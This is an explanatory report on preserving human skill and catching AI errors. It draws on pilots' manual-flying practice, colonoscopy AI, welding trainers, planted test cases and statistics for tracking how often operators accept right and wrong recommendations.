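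The advice is not binding, and neither is similar advice from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), by RASG-PA, a safety group for the Americas, reports that manual flying averaged less than five minutes of flight time at three large airlines. In a survey it cites, 62% of respondents from Latin America and the Caribbean said their airline did not allow manual flying without limitations. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a working group of the United Nations' aviation agency found that many pilots still rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills.

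Manual practice is an established policy, but its effect is uncertain. The FAA based its guidelines on studies of accidents and incidents, which can show that poor manual flying contributes to crashes but not how much practice would prevent them. A little practice may restore much of a pilot's skill. According to a 2011 master's thesis quoted by RASG-PA, pilots regained up to 75% of their proficiency within five minutes of practice after a break. But a pilot may not have five minutes to regain proficiency when the autopilot disconnects.

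### What hospitals have begun

Diaz (2026) reported in October in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital system, applies a scrutiny framework to every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*.

The clearest examples of practice without the tool come from teaching. AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* describes a lecturer who sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, and another who tells students to think before checking AI. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine, notes in the same article that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. He proposes designing medical AI that periodically tests or coaches its users.

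Health leaders have not agreed on which skills need this protection. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health, who asked which skills doctors need to retain, since "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is unavailable. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at another health system, recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. His example is a good reason not to preserve every old skill, although patients who had complications in the meantime still needed a surgeon who could perform open surgery.

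Unaided practice on patients also means that doctors miss some adenomas the software would have helped them find. In the pooled trials that Zhou cites, the software raised the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points. With that gain, a clinic that turned the software off for 100 of every 1,000 examinations would miss adenomas in about eight more patients. If this practice kept the doctors' unaided detection rate 6 points higher than it would otherwise be, the clinic would make up for those misses only if the software was unavailable for about 133 further examinations. Such practice is hard to justify as preparation for breakdowns alone, though it would be worth more if it also made doctors more alert when the software was on.

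Doctors could instead search recorded colonoscopies without the software's marks. This takes their time but doesn't deny any patient the benefit of the software. However, it doesn't exercise their skill at steering the camera, and they know that no patient depends on the result. Practice is easier to arrange for welders, who can set the voltage by hand on scrap plate, which uses some metal and an hour's work. No controlled trial appears to have tested either kind of practice, so the case for both rests on the analogy with pilots.

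### Withholding and fading help for beginners

Beginners have no skill to maintain yet, so the question for them is when to start using the software and when to take it away. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI in endoscopy, which Pedersen and colleagues mention as a response to unresolved questions about how doctors and AI work together. Their trial accepted only doctors who had performed at least 100 colonoscopies, to ensure that everyone could carry out the procedure adequately. A training programme could withhold the software until a similar point, but the trial did not test whether trainees learn better that way than by using it from the start.

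Fading means reducing help gradually as the learner improves. WeldAR (Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2026), an experimental system for teaching MIG welding, shows why this might be useful. It has a headset built into the welding helmet and a tracking device attached to the torch. During a real weld, the learner sees indicators for the torch's distance, angles and speed, which are green within the target range and red outside it.

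The researchers tested WeldAR on 24 people with no welding training. In a session of about 90 minutes, everyone trained once with WeldAR and once with instructional videos, which they watched before practising without feedback. Half started with WeldAR. Participants welded 28 lines in each kind of training, and immediately after each they welded six more with no guidance.

The tests measured performance after the guidance was removed. The first test gives the fairest comparison, because at that point 12 people had trained only with WeldAR and 12 only with the videos. Those who had used WeldAR stayed closer to the targets (p = 0.032). They did better on travel speed and on one of the two torch angles, but not on the distance between torch and plate.

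Xu and colleagues conclude that the learners had truly internalised the skill, because those who started with WeldAR did about as well on their second test, after the videos, as on their first. This conclusion is too strong, because they had welded another 28 practice lines by then, which could have hidden some forgetting, and 12 people are too few to rule out a modest decline. Nobody returned for a test a week later. The scores also measure how people moved the torch, not whether the welds were sound. Because the video group practised without any feedback, the trial does not show how WeldAR compares with an instructor.

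The guidance stopped all at once, so the trial did not test fading either. Several participants would have liked it to fade. Twenty participants mentioned using the sound of the arc as a cue, and six said the display became distracting once they started to notice the sound, the vibration and the weld pool. Xu and colleagues cite research on other physical skills in which people remembered more when feedback became less frequent, and suggest reducing WeldAR's guidance as a learner's performance becomes steadier.

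WeldAR trains beginners' hand movements but does not teach them to judge voltage or wire speed. An instructor could gradually withdraw a synergic preset in a similar way. Learners would first weld with the preset, then choose a voltage before seeing the machine's value, and finally work without it. They would spoil more plates than learners who always used the preset, and no one has tested whether they would get better at spotting a bad setting.

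### Planted test cases

Practice without the tool does not show whether operators catch the software's mistakes during normal work. Airports measure something similar in baggage screening. Real bombs are far too rare to show how often screeners miss them, so X-ray machines occasionally add an artificial image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the machine reveals that the threat was a test. It also records the tests that screeners miss.

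An agreement rate cannot show how well people catch the software's errors. Clinicians at two hospitals could both sign 99% of draft notes unchanged, but if each hospital planted 50 errors in the drafts, clinicians at one might catch 45 and those at the other only five.

The airport method tests only whether people notice a threat. To test whether they resist bad advice, a hospital would have to plant wrong recommendations. For image-reading software, these should include marks on healthy tissue and missing marks where there is disease, because a reader who dismisses false marks may still overlook an unmarked cancer. The errors should resemble ones the software has made, or clinicians may learn to recognise the tests.

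Unlike an artificial gun, a planted wrong diagnosis could hurt someone if it is missed. A radiology department could avoid that harm by mixing old scans with known answers into the day's work and keeping the results out of patients' records. Planting an error in a current patient's note would be riskier, because the system would have to remove it reliably before anyone acted on the note. A welding shop could plant an error safely by loading a horizontal preset before a welder makes a vertical test piece that will be scrapped.

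The experiments by Dratsch, Qazi and Biro used planted errors successfully, but only in test sessions where no patient was at risk. The case for planting errors in everyday clinical work or welding rests on the analogy with airports. Each test also takes time that an operator could have spent on a real case. Staff should know that tests will occur, though not when, since secret tests would probably damage their trust in the software and their employer.

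### Recording what operators do with right and wrong advice

AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, suggests that hospitals add AI categories to their incident reports and compare a tool's real performance with the supplier's figures. These measures check the tool but reveal little about the people using it, and an incident is reported only if somebody notices it. Even basic follow-up may be rare. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal system for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after its launch, though some of the hospitals may have had one.

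To find out how operators handle advice, an organisation could do the following:

1. Have the operator record a first judgement before the recommendation appears.
2. Store the recommendation, along with the software's version.
3. Record the operator's final decision.
4. Find out the right answer, preferably from someone who has not seen the first three records.
5. Calculate separately how often operators accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones.

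These steps follow the before-and-after design that researchers use to measure appropriate reliance, but apparently no one has tested the full scheme in routine work. In an invented example, inspectors judge 1,000 weld images as sound or faulty, and the software is right 98% of the time.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 980 | 20 |
| Inspector's first judgement was right | 880 | 12 |
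| Inspector's final decision was right | 950 | 8 |

The inspectors accepted 950 of the 980 right recommendations (97%) and 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60%). Their overall agreement with the software, 96.2%, doesn't show this difference. The software clearly helped them, since they were right 892 times at first and 958 times in the end. But the software alone would have been right 980 times. Their overrides fixed eight of its errors and introduced 30 new ones.

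The figure for right recommendations is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 96% to 98%. The inspectors rejected eight of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 40%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The company has only 12 cases that show how often inspectors abandon a correct judgement to follow the software, and they did so in four of them.

Suppose a year later the inspectors reject only four of 20 wrong recommendations. Their rejection rate has halved from 40% to 20%, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, the company would need around 80 wrong recommendations each year, or about 4,000 images. If the software were right 99.5% of the time, the company would need about 16,000 images.

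Planting 40 wrong recommendations among the 1,000 images would bring the total to 60. If inspectors still rejected 40% of them, the interval would narrow to about 29% to 53%. But nearly 6% of recommendations would then be wrong, instead of the usual 2%, which may make inspectors more suspicious. The company should also report planted and real errors separately, in case inspectors find one kind easier to catch.

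Establishing the correct answer for each image may be the most expensive step. The company could save money by investigating only the 112 images on which the inspector's first judgement differed from the software's, but this would uncover only 12 of the software's 20 errors. The other eight are among the 888 images on which both gave the same answer, and a random sample of 100 of those would on average contain fewer than one error. Planted cases are most valuable for checking on shared errors like these, because the company already knows the correct answers.

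Recording first judgements also takes time, more than eight hours for 1,000 judgements at 30 seconds each. Recording them for only a tenth of the images would cut this to 50 minutes but capture only about two wrong recommendations a year. A small workshop could collect more of these cases by pooling its results with those of other users of the same machine.

### When monitoring discourages practice

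The same records are even less suitable for ranking or disciplining individual workers. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to have an 80% chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 35%. One doctor performed only 14 in the last phase, so a single extra patient with a polyp would have changed that doctor's rate by 7 percentage points. If ten inspectors shared the 1,000 weld images equally, each would see about two wrong recommendations, which is too few to show whether an inspector who accepted both was careless or unlucky.

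Workers who expect punishment may also change what they record. An inspector could enter a vague first judgement, or look at the software's answer before entering one, and the company would lose the information it was paying for.

Fear of monitoring can discourage pilots from the manual flying that keeps them skilled. Airlines routinely analyse flight data for unusual speeds, angles and descents, which are more likely when a pilot flies by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists fear of being flagged among the causes of declining manual skill, alongside restrictive policies and too much reliance on simulators. RASG-PA recommends that airlines accept more variation in the data while pilots are practising and reassure pilots that they will not be punished for flying manually. A hospital that asks doctors to work without AI should likewise expect their results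 to be somewhat worse on those days and not count the difference against them.
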